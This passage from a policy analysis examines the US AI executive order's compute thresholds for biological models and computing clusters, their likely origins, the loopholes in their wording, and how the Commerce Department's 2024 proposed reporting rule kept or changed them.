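The last possibility is that somebody judged biological models to be more dangerous per training operation and therefore picked a much lower number. This fits the order's general concern with biological weapons, but no measurement existed that a drafter could have used to decide whether to lower the number by a factor of a hundred, a thousand or ten thousand.

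The first route is the most convincing because it reproduces both numbers without an extra assumption about risk. It does require that the drafters missed xTrimoPGLM, or left it out because a US reporting requirement was unlikely to reach a developer in China. They could easily have missed it, since the model was a few months old and Epoch AI's study, which drew attention to it, came out after the order. If they had started from xTrimoPGLM, the same method would have given 10^24.

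The neighbouring powers of ten also had drawbacks. Epoch AI found more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of the threshold, so a threshold of 10^22 would have covered much of the field, including academic work. A threshold of 10^24 would have been above every known biological model, and the drafters might have worried about waiting too long.

### Who could afford to cross it

The same official's assurance that the duty would spare academic developers was safe at 10^26 operations, where a run was estimated to cost $70 million to $200 million. But at the same cost per operation, a run of 10^23 would cost only $70,000 to $200,000. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 report, gives a higher figure, in the high millions of dollars for a run of 10^24, which implies somewhat under $1 million for 10^23. A well-funded university laboratory could pay either amount.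 A hundred A100s running at 40% utilisation would complete 10^23 operations in about three months.

Section 4.2(a) placed the reporting duty on "companies", which may have left out academic developers. This matters more in biology than elsewhere, because universities produce most of the published models. Excluding universities would mean the order missed a large part of the field it was aimed at, but if they were covered, some of the reports would have come from research groups with no legal department and no experience of testing for misuse.

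One of Heim and Koessler's doubts about a compute threshold for biology is that a threshold is hard to administer if too many people can cross it. This problem hardly arose while the order was in force, because very few developers trained models large enough to cross the threshold.

### "Primarily" and "biological sequence data"

The order set no percentage for "primarily" and no way to measure one, so a developer could count tokens, files or operations and get different answers. The natural reading is more than half, but that leaves a gap, which Epoch AI pointed out within three months of the signing.

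Suppose a company trains a general model with 10^25 operations on about 10 trillion tokens, which is typical for a training run of that size. It could add every known protein sequence, about 1.4 trillion tokens, and biology would still make up only around an eighth of the total. The model would be below the general threshold, and the biological threshold would not apply to it. But it would have been trained on more protein data than xTrimoPGLM, and it might be at least as good at biology.

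Further training creates a similar gap. If a developer trains a text model with 6 × 10^23 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^23 to train it on protein sequences, biology accounts for a quarter of the compute, so the model probably isn't "primarily" biological. The threshold would apply to a model trained from scratch on proteins with the same 2 × 10^23 operations. The first model could well be more worrying, since it could also answer questions in plain English. Sandbrink expected that chatbots adapted to biological data might eventually become the most powerful design tools.

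"Biological sequence data" certainly includes strings of DNA, RNA and amino acids, but it is unclear whether it includes three-dimensional protein structures. This matters because ESM3, the successor to ESM-2, was trained on the sequence, structure and function of proteins. A developer who wanted to avoid reporting could argue that structures and functions are not sequences, and that sequences made up less than half of the training data. The White House could have closed this gap by adding "or structure", as *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a proposal from biosecurity researchers, later did.

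The phrase "primarily biological sequence data" probably excludes models that design small molecules, since they mostly learn from databases of chemicals. Yet researchers had already used one such model, built for drug discovery, to generate plausible new chemical weapons in an experiment that Sandbrink cites.

The narrow wording has some justification, though. The evidence that more compute produces a better biological model is strongest for models that learn from sequences, so these were the sensible choice if the drafters wanted compute to indicate a model's capability.

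### Whether a specialised model met the legal definition

The reporting duty applied to developers of potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models that were broadly trained, widely useful and possibly dangerous, with tens of billions of parameters. A protein model does not fit this definition neatly, and lawyers' two readings of the order lead to different results for such a model.

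Morrison Foerster read the order as probably covering any model over a threshold automatically, so a protein model above 10^23 would be covered regardless of its other characteristics. Researchers who wrote about the biological threshold mostly assumed the same. Epoch AI described the two numbers as defining categories of models that had to report in the meantime, and CSET and Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, wrote in similar terms. The order's wording gives this reading some support. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports for "any model" over the numbers, and it referred to "potential" dual-use foundation models, so a developer did not have to be sure that a model was dangerous.

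On Covington's reading, a model also had to satisfy the definition. Most models that reached the threshold would have been large enough to meet its size condition. A protein model with 3 billion parameters would need about 5.6 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations, four times Epoch AI's estimate of all known protein data, though a developer could repeat the data or add DNA. xTrimoPGLM, with 100 billion parameters, easily met the size condition.

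The main difficulty is breadth, because a biologist might consider a protein model trained on sequences from bacteria, plants and animals broad, while a chatbot developer would consider it narrow. The order's example of biological danger also fits these models poorly, because it is about making weapons substantially easier for *non-experts* to design or obtain. If Sandbrink was right that design tools mainly help experts, the models given their own threshold were the least likely to match that example. The three dangers in the definition were only examples, so a mismatch would not by itself have excluded a model, but a company's lawyers would have raised it.

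The automatic reading is the better one for biological models. If a model had to be as general as a chatbot to count, the lower number would have applied to almost nothing, and it is hard to see why anyone would have written it.

The EU's AI Act has no separate compute number for biological models. It has rules for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Halstead thought that biological tools fell into neither category as the act stood, though it was unclear whether the definition of "general-purpose" could cover some of them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 could qualify, but concedes that the act is ambiguous on biological models. Training ESM3 also took only about a tenth of the 10^25 operations at which the act presumes a systemic risk, so a regulator would have to rely on the act's other criteria.

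### Later models above the threshold

EvolutionaryScale, a start-up whose founders had built the earlier ESM models, launched ESM3 on 25 June 2024, eight months after the order was signed (EvolutionaryScale, 2024). The model had 98 billion parameters. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' own account, gives its training compute as more than 10^24 operations, which they believed was the most anyone had used for a biological model. They reported that it had designed a fluorescent protein so unlike natural ones that evolution would have needed some 500 million years to produce it. ESM3 was the first American model known to have clearly passed the biological threshold.

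The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, in early 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. Its training very probably took more than 10^23 operations, because a model with 40 billion parameters passes that number after about 420 billion tokens, less than half as many as xTrimoPGLM was trained on.

| Model | Released or described | Parameters | Training compute | Position relative to 10^23 |
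|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 2022 | 15 billion | About 4 × 10^22 | Below |
| Galactica | 2022 | 120 billion | More than 10^23 | Above, but trained mostly on text |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | July 2023 | 100 billion | About 6 × 10^23 | Six times above |
| ESM3 | June 2024 | 98 billion | More than 10^24 | More than ten times above |
| Evo 2 | Early 2025 | 40 billion | No figure; above 10^23 if it used over 420 billion tokens | Very probably above |

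Halstead, writing after ESM3 appeared, knew of only three models trained with more than 10^23 operations: xTrimoPGLM, ESM3 and Galactica. He wrote that the reporting requirement might apply to just one existing model. He didn't name it, but ESM3 is the only one left if we exclude xTrimoPGLM because it is Chinese and Galactica because it was trained mostly on text.

Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which looked at more than 360 models in 2025, found that the compute used to train large biological models grew rapidly only from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed. By Epoch AI's 2026 count, the biggest biological training runs still used around 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the number used for leading chatbots. An extrapolation in early 2024 would have suggested that the threshold would soon cover many models, because Epoch AI had calculated that compute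 had grown eight to ten times a year over six years. At that rate, a successor to ESM-2, which was a factor of 2.5 below the threshold, would have reached it in about five months.

### Compute as a measure of biological risk

The best case for a compute threshold in biology comes from ESM3's developers, who say that larger protein models gain abilities that smaller ones lack, as larger chatbots do. xTrimoPGLM also beat the largest ESM-2 on most of its developers' tests. But both groups had a stake in the results, and their tests measured performance on useful biology, not how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

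Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds for general models, were "uncertain" whether such thresholds make sense for models trained on biological data. They thought data quality mattered much more for highly specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, than for chatbots, and that researchers had not properly established whether the ability of these tools grows with compute. They thought a threshold could work for broader models such as ESM3, though the evidence there was also thin.

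Later work has mostly strengthened the doubts. For its 2026 report, Epoch AI, which usually puts compute at the centre of its analysis, collected 1,196 biological models released since September 2024 and concluded that compute did not appear to be the main obstacle to progress. The availability and quality of data seemed to matter more, and compute might matter even less for misuse. Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, far too few to come near 10^23 operations in normal training. About one in five started from an existing model, most often ESM-2, which was itself below the threshold.

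The content of biological training data can matter more than the amount. Only about 2% of entries in UniProtKB, a large protein database, come from viruses. Removing them would reduce training operations by roughly 2%, which would rarely change whether a model crosses a compute threshold. But when ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of one version, it became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. Evo 2's developers also filtered out some pathogen sequences. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ greatly in their ability to work with viruses, which is the ability that worries governments most.

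*AI and biosecurity* builds this into its proposal, which would begin oversight at more than 10^26 operations for models trained on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data, and at some lower amount for models trained on especially sensitive data. The first threshold is a thousand times higher than the order's 10^23, and no specialised biological model has come close to it. In effect, the proposal would exempt nearly all of these models unless their developers used sensitive data. The sensitivity of the data is a better test of risk than 10^23 operations, but it is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide which data are sensitive, and publishing a list would show attackers where to look.

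Halstead preferred that governments regularly review published research on biological tools for signs of dangerous abilities. He was also sceptical of red-team tests, whose results the order required companies to report. Testers can check whether a chatbot repeats known facts about weapons, but to find out whether a design tool can invent a worse virus, they might have to use it to design one and then make the virus, which could be more dangerous than not knowing.

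The order's reports would still have given the government information about safeguards that it had few other ways to get. In Epoch AI's 2026 collection, only 1.4% of the biological models that were not leading chatbots had any documented safeguards. A company that used more than 10^23 operations to train a biological model would have had to describe how it protected the model and whether it had tested for misuse. But the threshold would have covered only a handful of models, and training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a biological model is.

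## The number for computing clusters

No official or adviser is known to have publicly explained why the order set the threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that fast could train a model of 10^26 operations in about a month, so the drafters may have worked back from the general threshold, but no source says so. The threshold was several times the speed of the largest clusters AI companies had announced by October 2023, measured in the number format most developers then used.

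### What each condition excluded

The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", so a company with fifty small data centres didn't have to add them together. The order doesn't define a data centre, so an owner with two neighbouring buildings could have argued that they were two data centres. By contrast, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 large AI systems, treats all the chips on one continuous campus as a single system.

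The networking condition distinguishes a cluster from a collection of separate computers. Machines training one model together have to exchange the results of their calculations constantly, and slow links leave the chips idle. If one machine had to send another a 16-bit update for each of the 175 billion parameters in a model the size of GPT-3, it would send 2,800 gigabits. This would take 28 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, but 47 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, the speed of an ordinary office network. Developers divide the work so that no machine has to send everything at once, but fast chips connected by slow cables are still of little use for training a large model.

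The 100 Gbit/s networking condition excluded few serious training clusters, since Nvidia's own servers for the A100 gave each chip a 200 Gbit/s link. BIS later proposed raising the figure. The order probably meant the speed of each connection, but the condition was slightly ambiguous. Understanding AI paraphrased it as "internal bandwidth", which could mean all the traffic that a cluster can carry. On that reading, eleven machines with 10 Gbit/s links would pass, and the condition would exclude almost nothing.

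The phrase "transitively connected" made the clause broader. Two halves of a data centre joined by a single fast cable counted as one cluster, even though one cable could not carry the traffic of a large training run between them. A cloud company might therefore have had to add together groups of chips that it rented to different customers and never used as one machine.

The speed had to be "for training AI", which excludes Bitcoin-mining farms. Their machines perform enormous numbers of integer operations, which the order counted, but their chips can only mine.

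The order uses "greater than" for the two model thresholds and "over" for the networking speed, but it describes a cluster as "having" a capacity of 10^20. This is a small drafting flaw, because read literally it would exempt faster clusters, though probably nobody read it that way.

### How many chips reach 10^20

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on how the owner measures their speed. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nvidia's data sheet lists an 8-bit speed twice as high again, which the chip can reach only with sparsity, a shortcut in which it skips many calculations because half of the numbers involved are zero.

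| Chip and number format | Maximum operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | About 320,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | About 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | About 50,500 |
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | About 25,300 |

The same threshold could therefore mean 25,300 H100s or 101,000. *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, published by the trade publication DatacenterDynamics in the week of the signing, noted that the order did not specify a number format. The article called 16-bit the most likely choice, because AI companies usually quote performance that way.

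The order's wording partly supports the 8-bit figure. The threshold was based on the *theoretical maximum* speed for training AI, and Clark pointed out that some developers, such as Inflection, had already trained models with 8-bit numbers. If a chip can train a model in that format, its 8-bit speed is its maximum. The sparsity figure is harder to defend, because developers generally can't use sparsity in training. But an owner who copied the largest number from the data sheet would have reported a cluster a quarter of the size required under the 16-bit reading.

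A threshold in operations per second has an advantage over one in number of chips because it counts each chip by its performance, regardless of age or maker. But as chips improve, clusters with fewer of them reach the threshold. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a cluster that needed 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold would need fewer than 10,000 new chips about five years later.

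### The link with the general threshold

The arithmetic that connects the two thresholds is short:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

That is the time at full speed, but at 40% utilisation the run would take about 29 days. A month is a reasonable length for a large training run, which suggests that someone chose the cluster threshold with the general one in mind. The neighbouring powers of ten fit less well, since at the same utilisation a cluster capable of 10^19 operations per second would need more than nine months and one capable of 10^21 would need about three days.

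This is still only an inference. Dividing any whole power of ten by another gives a round number, so the round result here is not evidence. A month is also not an obvious limit, because developers do train for longer. The 10,000 H100s in Clark's 145-day example have a combined maximum speed of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. That is a fifth of the cluster threshold, so nobody would have had to report the cluster, although the developer would have had to report the model.

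*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, says that the high threshold would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models. It estimates that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. That is probably too many, since about 38,000 would be enough at the chip's peak 16-bit speed and the same utilisation. Even 60,000 H100s would reach only about 59% of the cluster threshold.

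So 10^20 was about right for finding the few places where a company could train a reportable model quickly, but if the drafters wanted to find every place where a company could train one, it was too high and 10^19 would have worked much better.

There is some evidence that the higher figure would still have given an early warning. Pilz and colleagues compared the largest company-owned clusters with the largest known training runs between 2019 and 2025, and found that the clusters were consistently about ten times faster than the runs required. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes a cluster capable of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second. If the pattern held, the largest cluster at the time of the first such run would run at around 3 × 10^20, and the first cluster to pass 10^20 would have appeared about a year earlier. However, the warning would have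 come from the cluster's owner, who was not necessarily the developer training the model.

The cluster threshold has no sensible relation to the threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at its threshold would complete that many operations in 42 minutes.

### The largest clusters in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Meta was building a research cluster of 16,000 A100s, and the start-up Inflection AI was building one of 22,000 H100s. These were among the largest that any AI company had announced. With 16-bit numbers, Meta's cluster would reach about 5% of the threshold and Inflection's about 22%. Inflection's would be below the threshold however its operations were counted, reaching 87% with 8-bit numbers and sparsity.

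The cluster threshold was about 4.6 times the 16-bit speed of Inflection's planned cluster, and the general threshold was about 4.8 times the estimated compute of GPT-4. The similar ratios suggest that the drafters may have arrived at 10^20 by taking the biggest cluster anyone had announced and rounding up to the next power of ten, as officials seem to have done with GPT-4's compute. They could then have checked that a cluster of that speed could train a 10^26 model in about a month. There is no evidence that they did either, but both methods would have led to the same number. If they had overlooked Inflection's cluster and started from Meta's, they would have rounded up to 10^19.

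| Cluster | Chips | Speed at 16 bits | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's research cluster, under construction in 2023 | 16,000 A100s | 5 × 10^18 | 5% |
| Inflection AI's cluster, under construction in 2023 | 22,000 H100s | 2.2 × 10^19 | 22% |
| Colossus, September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10^19 | 99% |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 H100s and H200s | 2.0 × 10^20 | 200% |

Elon Musk's company xAI announced in September 2024 that Colossus, the cluster it had built in Memphis, was running. The cluster had about 100,000 H100s, some 1,000 short of the threshold at 16 bits but nearly twice the threshold at 8 bits. At the end of October 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its next models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, which may have been just over the threshold at 16 bits.

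Pilz and colleagues put Colossus at 200,000 chips and 2 × 10^20 operations per second in March 2025, when it was the fastest system they knew of. That is the first figure clearly above the threshold for 16-bit operations, and it dates from about two months after Trump revoked the order. The best estimate is therefore that a cluster first passed the threshold in autumn 2024 if the owner counted 8-bit operations, and between then and early 2025 if the owner counted 16-bit ones. An earlier cluster may have been missed, because Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and they know little about the clusters Google builds with its own chips.

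The reporting duty could have begun earlier than these dates, because it also covered anyone acquiring or developing a "potential" large cluster. For example, a company halfway through building a 200,000-chip cluster in 2024 already had to report it.

The threshold could have affected very few owners, because only a giant company or a government could buy a cluster that large. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the larger version of Colossus cost $7 billion and that the cluster needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 American households. A cluster exactly at the threshold would have needed around half as much money and power. A start-up could conceivably raise the money for a 10^26 training run, since a developer could rent the chips for roughly $70 million to $200 million.

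If recent growth continues, Pilz and colleagues expect the leading system in June 2030 to reach 2 × 10^22 operations per second, 200 times the order's threshold. They count a system as an AI supercomputer only if it has at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it starts running, so a new cluster at the order's threshold would not qualify in June 2030.

### Why the drafters would register hardware as well as models

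The order gives no reason for asking about clusters separately. Alstott had suggested a reason in his Senate testimony, where he described a large concentration of hardware as the first stage in a model's development. A cluster exists before the model, so the government could learn of it before training starts.

A cluster is also hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing hardware is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because it is physical, measurable and made by a small number of companies. Anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds, but a company that wants 100,000 advanced chips has to buy them from one of a few suppliers, house them in a large building and secure a very large supply of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that infrared imaging could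 reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

A list of clusters would also have helped the government check what developers told it. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that the order gave no method for verifying reports on models. If BIS knew where the biggest clusters were and heard of no large training runs on them, it could at least have asked the owners why. But the cluster reports did not have to name the owners' customers or describe what those customers were doing.

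RAND had been recommending such reports since the spring. *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 19 April, urged the Defense Department to "use Defense Production Act authorities" to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. Its example sizes were more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, more than 10^27 bit operations for a training run and more than 100 billion parameters for a model.

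Matheny's testimony matches the structure of section 4.2(a) more closely than anything in the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues does. Matheny named the law that Biden later used, and he put clusters and models into the same reporting scheme more than six months before the signing. His figure for training runs, about 6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, is also the one that Fist and colleagues gave in July. The testimony makes RAND the most likely source of the idea for the order's cluster clause, though it doesn't prove that RAND wrote the clause.

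Matheny's example of 1,000 chips is a much less likely source of the number. A thousand H100s have a maximum speed of about 10^18 operations per second at 16 bits, a hundredth of the order's threshold. Alstott's example in September was 10,000 chips. If those were H100s, their maximum speed would be almost exactly 10^19, and even Nvidia's 8-bit figure with sparsity would only bring them to 40% of the threshold. Somebody therefore raised the figure by another factor of about ten between Alstott's testimony and the final order, or arrived at 10^20 separately.

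Officials may have chosen the higher figure because a threshold of 10,000 chips would have covered clusters that already existed or were nearly finished, including Meta's and Inflection's. They had decided to leave existing models alone and may have wanted to treat existing hardware the same way. The higher figure also exempted universities and most cloud companies. Nobody has published an account of the decision.

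### Precedents in the chip export rules

The US government's October 2022 restrictions on chip exports to China, which Buchanan had worked on, already included rules based on computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered the chips, computers that contained them, and other goods meant for use in a supercomputer.

The export rule's definition of a supercomputer resembles the order's cluster clause. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a "maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. The order refers to "theoretical maximum computing capacity", so both definitions are based on what the hardware could do in principle. Both also require the machines to be close together, although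 the rule specified a volume and the order specified a data centre and a networking speed.

The wording is similar enough to suggest that a drafter knew the export rule, which would be unsurprising given Buchanan's role. The order's figure is exactly a thousand times the rule's 100 petaflops, but that ratio overstates the gap because the 100 petaflops is measured with 64-bit numbers, which chips process much more slowly than 16-bit ones. About 5,100 A100s would have met the 64-bit test for a supercomputer. At 16 bits, the same chips reach 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second, roughly a sixtieth of the order's threshold.

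The rule on individual chips also combined a threshold for computing speed with one for communication. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, it applied to chips that could send and receive at least 600 gigabytes per second in total. That equals 4,800 Gbit/s, or 48 times the order's networking figure, but the rule's figure was for traffic in and out of one chip, while the order's was for connections between machines. The reasoning behind both was that fast chips are most useful for AI when they can work together.

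That condition turned out to be a weakness, because Nvidia designed a version of the A100 with slower connections and sold it legally in China. BIS dropped the communication test for chips in a revised rule that the Federal Register published on 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed an order with a communication test for clusters. A cluster owner had much less reason to evade the test than a chip exporter did. Installing slow cables to avoid a report would ruin the cluster for training, while an exporter that didn't slow its chips would lose the Chinese market.

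The export rules also had a way to handle different number formats, which was to count bit operations, as Matheny did in his testimony. The 2023 rule replaced bit operations with a measure called total processing performance, which also accounts for the length of the numbers. An H100 gets the same score at 8 bits as at 16, because it is twice as fast with numbers half as long. If the order's drafters had used such a measure, 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits would have become 1.6 × 10^21 bit operations per second, and the threshold would have meant 101,000 H100s in either format.

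They didn't, which is the best evidence that the number was not borrowed directly from the export rules. No known official or published analysis connects the two. Matheny recommended export controls and cluster reports in the same paragraph, but as separate measures. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests only that a future AI regulator should coordinate with BIS's work on chips.

### Training across several sites and clusters used for other work

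A company could stay below the threshold by dividing its chips between data centres. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each would both reach about 59% of the threshold at 16-bit precision, so the company would not have to report either one. Together they could in theory complete 10^26 operations in 24 days at 40% utilisation.

Training a large system across several sites was difficult in 2023. Sastry and colleagues explain that developers concentrate their chips in one place because communication over long distances reduces efficiency, and *Governing Through the Cloud* stated in March 2024 that training large systems required chips at the same site. The single-site condition therefore matched the technology of the time, but it was likely to become outdated even if no company tried to avoid regulation. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, the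 output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. They expect that companies may spread training over several locations because no single one can supply enough.

Splitting the hardware could have hidden a foreign customer's model from the government, because the cloud providers' duty to report it depended on the cluster conditions. An American developer would still have had to report a large model.

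The clause could also cover clusters that nobody used to train AI. Companies use many of their chips to run finished models for customers, and a cluster used only to answer chatbot questions would have met the test. The test depended on what a cluster *could* do, and this breadth was probably deliberate, since an owner can switch from running models to training them without changing the hardware.

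Scientific supercomputers were another possible problem, because they can be very fast but spend much of their time on work such as climate simulation. In practice, the threshold was high enough to exclude them. Pilz and colleagues report that El Capitan, the largest known public system, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of Colossus's performance in 2025. That is about 4.4 × 10^19 operations per second, less than half the threshold.

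A lower threshold would have covered more of these machines, and the government would have had to work out which ones mattered. Ansari points out that power consumption alone isn't enough to tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that examines how the chips are working does better, and identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy in research cited by *Governing Through the Cloud*. But the paper warns that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake sends a false report to a regulator, and that a customer could disguise the work.

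## What the Commerce Department kept and changed

The Commerce Department could have replaced any of the order's numbers, but when BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it kept the two best-known ones, 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. It moved the biological threshold to a separate survey and rewrote the other conditions for clusters. It gave no reason for any of these decisions. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order four months later. The 10^26 figure remains in use because legislators in California and New York put it into state law.

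### The first mandatory reports

In January 2024, Gina Raimondo said at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act on AI companies. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a significant amount of computing power.

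BIS sent its survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers of "the most powerful AI systems" now had to report vital information, especially the results of safety tests. Owners of large clusters also had to report.

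This is hard to reconcile with the general threshold. No model is known to have passed 10^26 operations by January 2024, and a company can't have test results for a model it hasn't trained. BIS may have chosen the companies based on the models they planned to build, then asked about their existing ones, or it may have received mostly plans. It did not say how many companies had to answer, and the Defense Production Act generally bars it from publishing the answers.

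### The proposed rule for cloud providers

On 29 January, BIS also published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), its proposal for the separate duty on cloud companies. By default, the order applied this duty to models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the cluster conditions. BIS's proposed definition included neither the operations threshold nor the cluster threshold.

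The duty would cover any model that had "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model", or other "technical parameters of concern", and that could help with malicious cyber activity. BIS listed examples of that activity, from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. BIS would set the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules. It said only that one of them might be a minimum amount of compute for pre-training, the main stage of a model's training.

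The department therefore seems to have regarded 10^26 as provisional, at least for foreign customers. Agencies can usually issue interpretive rules without asking for public comment, so BIS could have changed the threshold quickly as models grew. It could also have used the words "parameters of concern" to cover a model that was trained with well under 10^26 operations but was unusually good at hacking.

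Cloud companies had to comment on a proposed reporting duty without knowing how large a training run would trigger it. BIS proposed to penalise a provider that knew or should have known about a reportable run and failed to report it, and its definition of knowledge included being aware that such a run was highly probable. It also asked commenters to suggest "red flags" that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a reportable model. A provider that can see only how many chip-hours a customer has used would need a numerical threshold more than most providers.

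Feldgoise and Dohmen, two researchers at CSET, advised BIS to hold back the AI monitoring provisions until it had persuaded allied countries to adopt similar rules. They supported the proposal's requirement that providers identify their customers. They probably made this distinction because a foreign developer could avoid an American report by renting chips from a company in another country.

### The order and the September 2024 rule compared

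The reporting rule for American developers and cluster owners appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. BIS wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions, and asked for comments on "updated collection parameters".

| Condition | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
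| Biological threshold | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | Theoretical maximum of more than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Included in "training" |
| Who reports on models | "Companies" | Any US person or organisation, including universities |

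BIS argued in most of its introduction that the defence industry needed reliable AI and that the government therefore needed information about it. That argument supports requiring reports, but it would apply equally to a threshold of 10^25 or 10^27.

BIS came closest to discussing the level in a passage about small businesses, where it wrote that the order's threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". This matches what officials had said in October 2023, when they wanted to leave existing models out. But BIS made the point to reassure small firms and did not present it as the reason for keeping 10^26.

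The words "without sparsity" partly clarified how to measure a chip's speed, which the order had left ambiguous. They ruled out the largest figure on Nvidia's data sheet, but BIS did not say whether to use the 8-bit or 16-bit speed, so the threshold remained uncertain by a factor of two.

**Networking.** BIS did not explain why it changed the networking threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) noted the change. Nvidia's A100 servers gave each chip a 200 Gbit/s link, and its H100 servers gave each chip 400, so 300 falls between the two generations. BIS could have chosen it to cover only clusters built for the newest chips.

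The change would have exempted few owners. A cluster of A100s would have needed about 320,000 chips to reach 10^20 at 16 bits, and nobody was building one. The higher figure made avoidance slightly easier, since an owner could have connected H100s with 200 Gbit/s links and reported nothing, though training would have been somewhat slower.

BIS dropped the order's condition that a cluster be in a single data centre. Two sites joined by a fast enough connection could then have counted as one cluster, which suits a time when developers were beginning to consider training across several locations. It is not certain that BIS intended this. Its request for comments refers to "networking", but the text of the regulation refers to "data center networking", and an owner could have argued that this term does not cover a cable between two cities.

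The September rule kept the cloud proposal's definition of training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. It added that this included fine-tuning, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. It does not make clear whether a developer had to add the compute for fine-tuning to the compute for pre-training. The duty applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, and a company could have described pre-training and fine-tuning as separate runs.

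The same phrase bears on the dispute about whether a model also had to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. In the introduction, BIS wrote that it intended the requirements to apply to dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions. But the regulation itself required a notification for *any* model trained above the threshold, and the definition became relevant only when BIS sent its follow-up questions. A developer would therefore have had to notify BIS before disputing whether its model met the definition.

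Notifications would be due every quarter and would have to cover plans for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after reporting, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that each quarter. A run of 10^26 operations can take several months, so BIS would normally have learned about a model before the developer finished training it.

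### The biological threshold and the count of companies

When it published the rule, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The range is surprisingly wide given that BIS had surveyed the most likely companies less than eight months before. BIS may have been protecting confidential answers, or unsure how owners would count a cluster's speed.

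The Commerce Department expected the rule to take up 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's working time. This would have been a trivial burden for a company that could spend $100 million on a training run.

These estimates may help explain how BIS handled the biological threshold. It said only that a separate survey would "address" models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and gave no date for the survey. Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, an agency must analyse a proposed rule's effect on small organisations unless it certifies that the rule won't significantly affect many of them. BIS certified this on the grounds that crossing the thresholds took "vast computing power".

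BIS described everyone affected by its proposed rule as a well-resourced technology company. That is true at 10^26 operations, but a run of 10^23, the order's threshold for biological models, probably cost less than $1 million. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, had passed that threshold with ESM3 less than three months before the rule was proposed. Independent non-profits and companies with annual revenue below $47 million can count as small organisations under the Regulatory Flexibility Act. If BIS had kept the 10^23 threshold, its description would have been wrong. It would also have sent universities the same quarterly questions as OpenAI, because it had defined "company" to include academic institutions.

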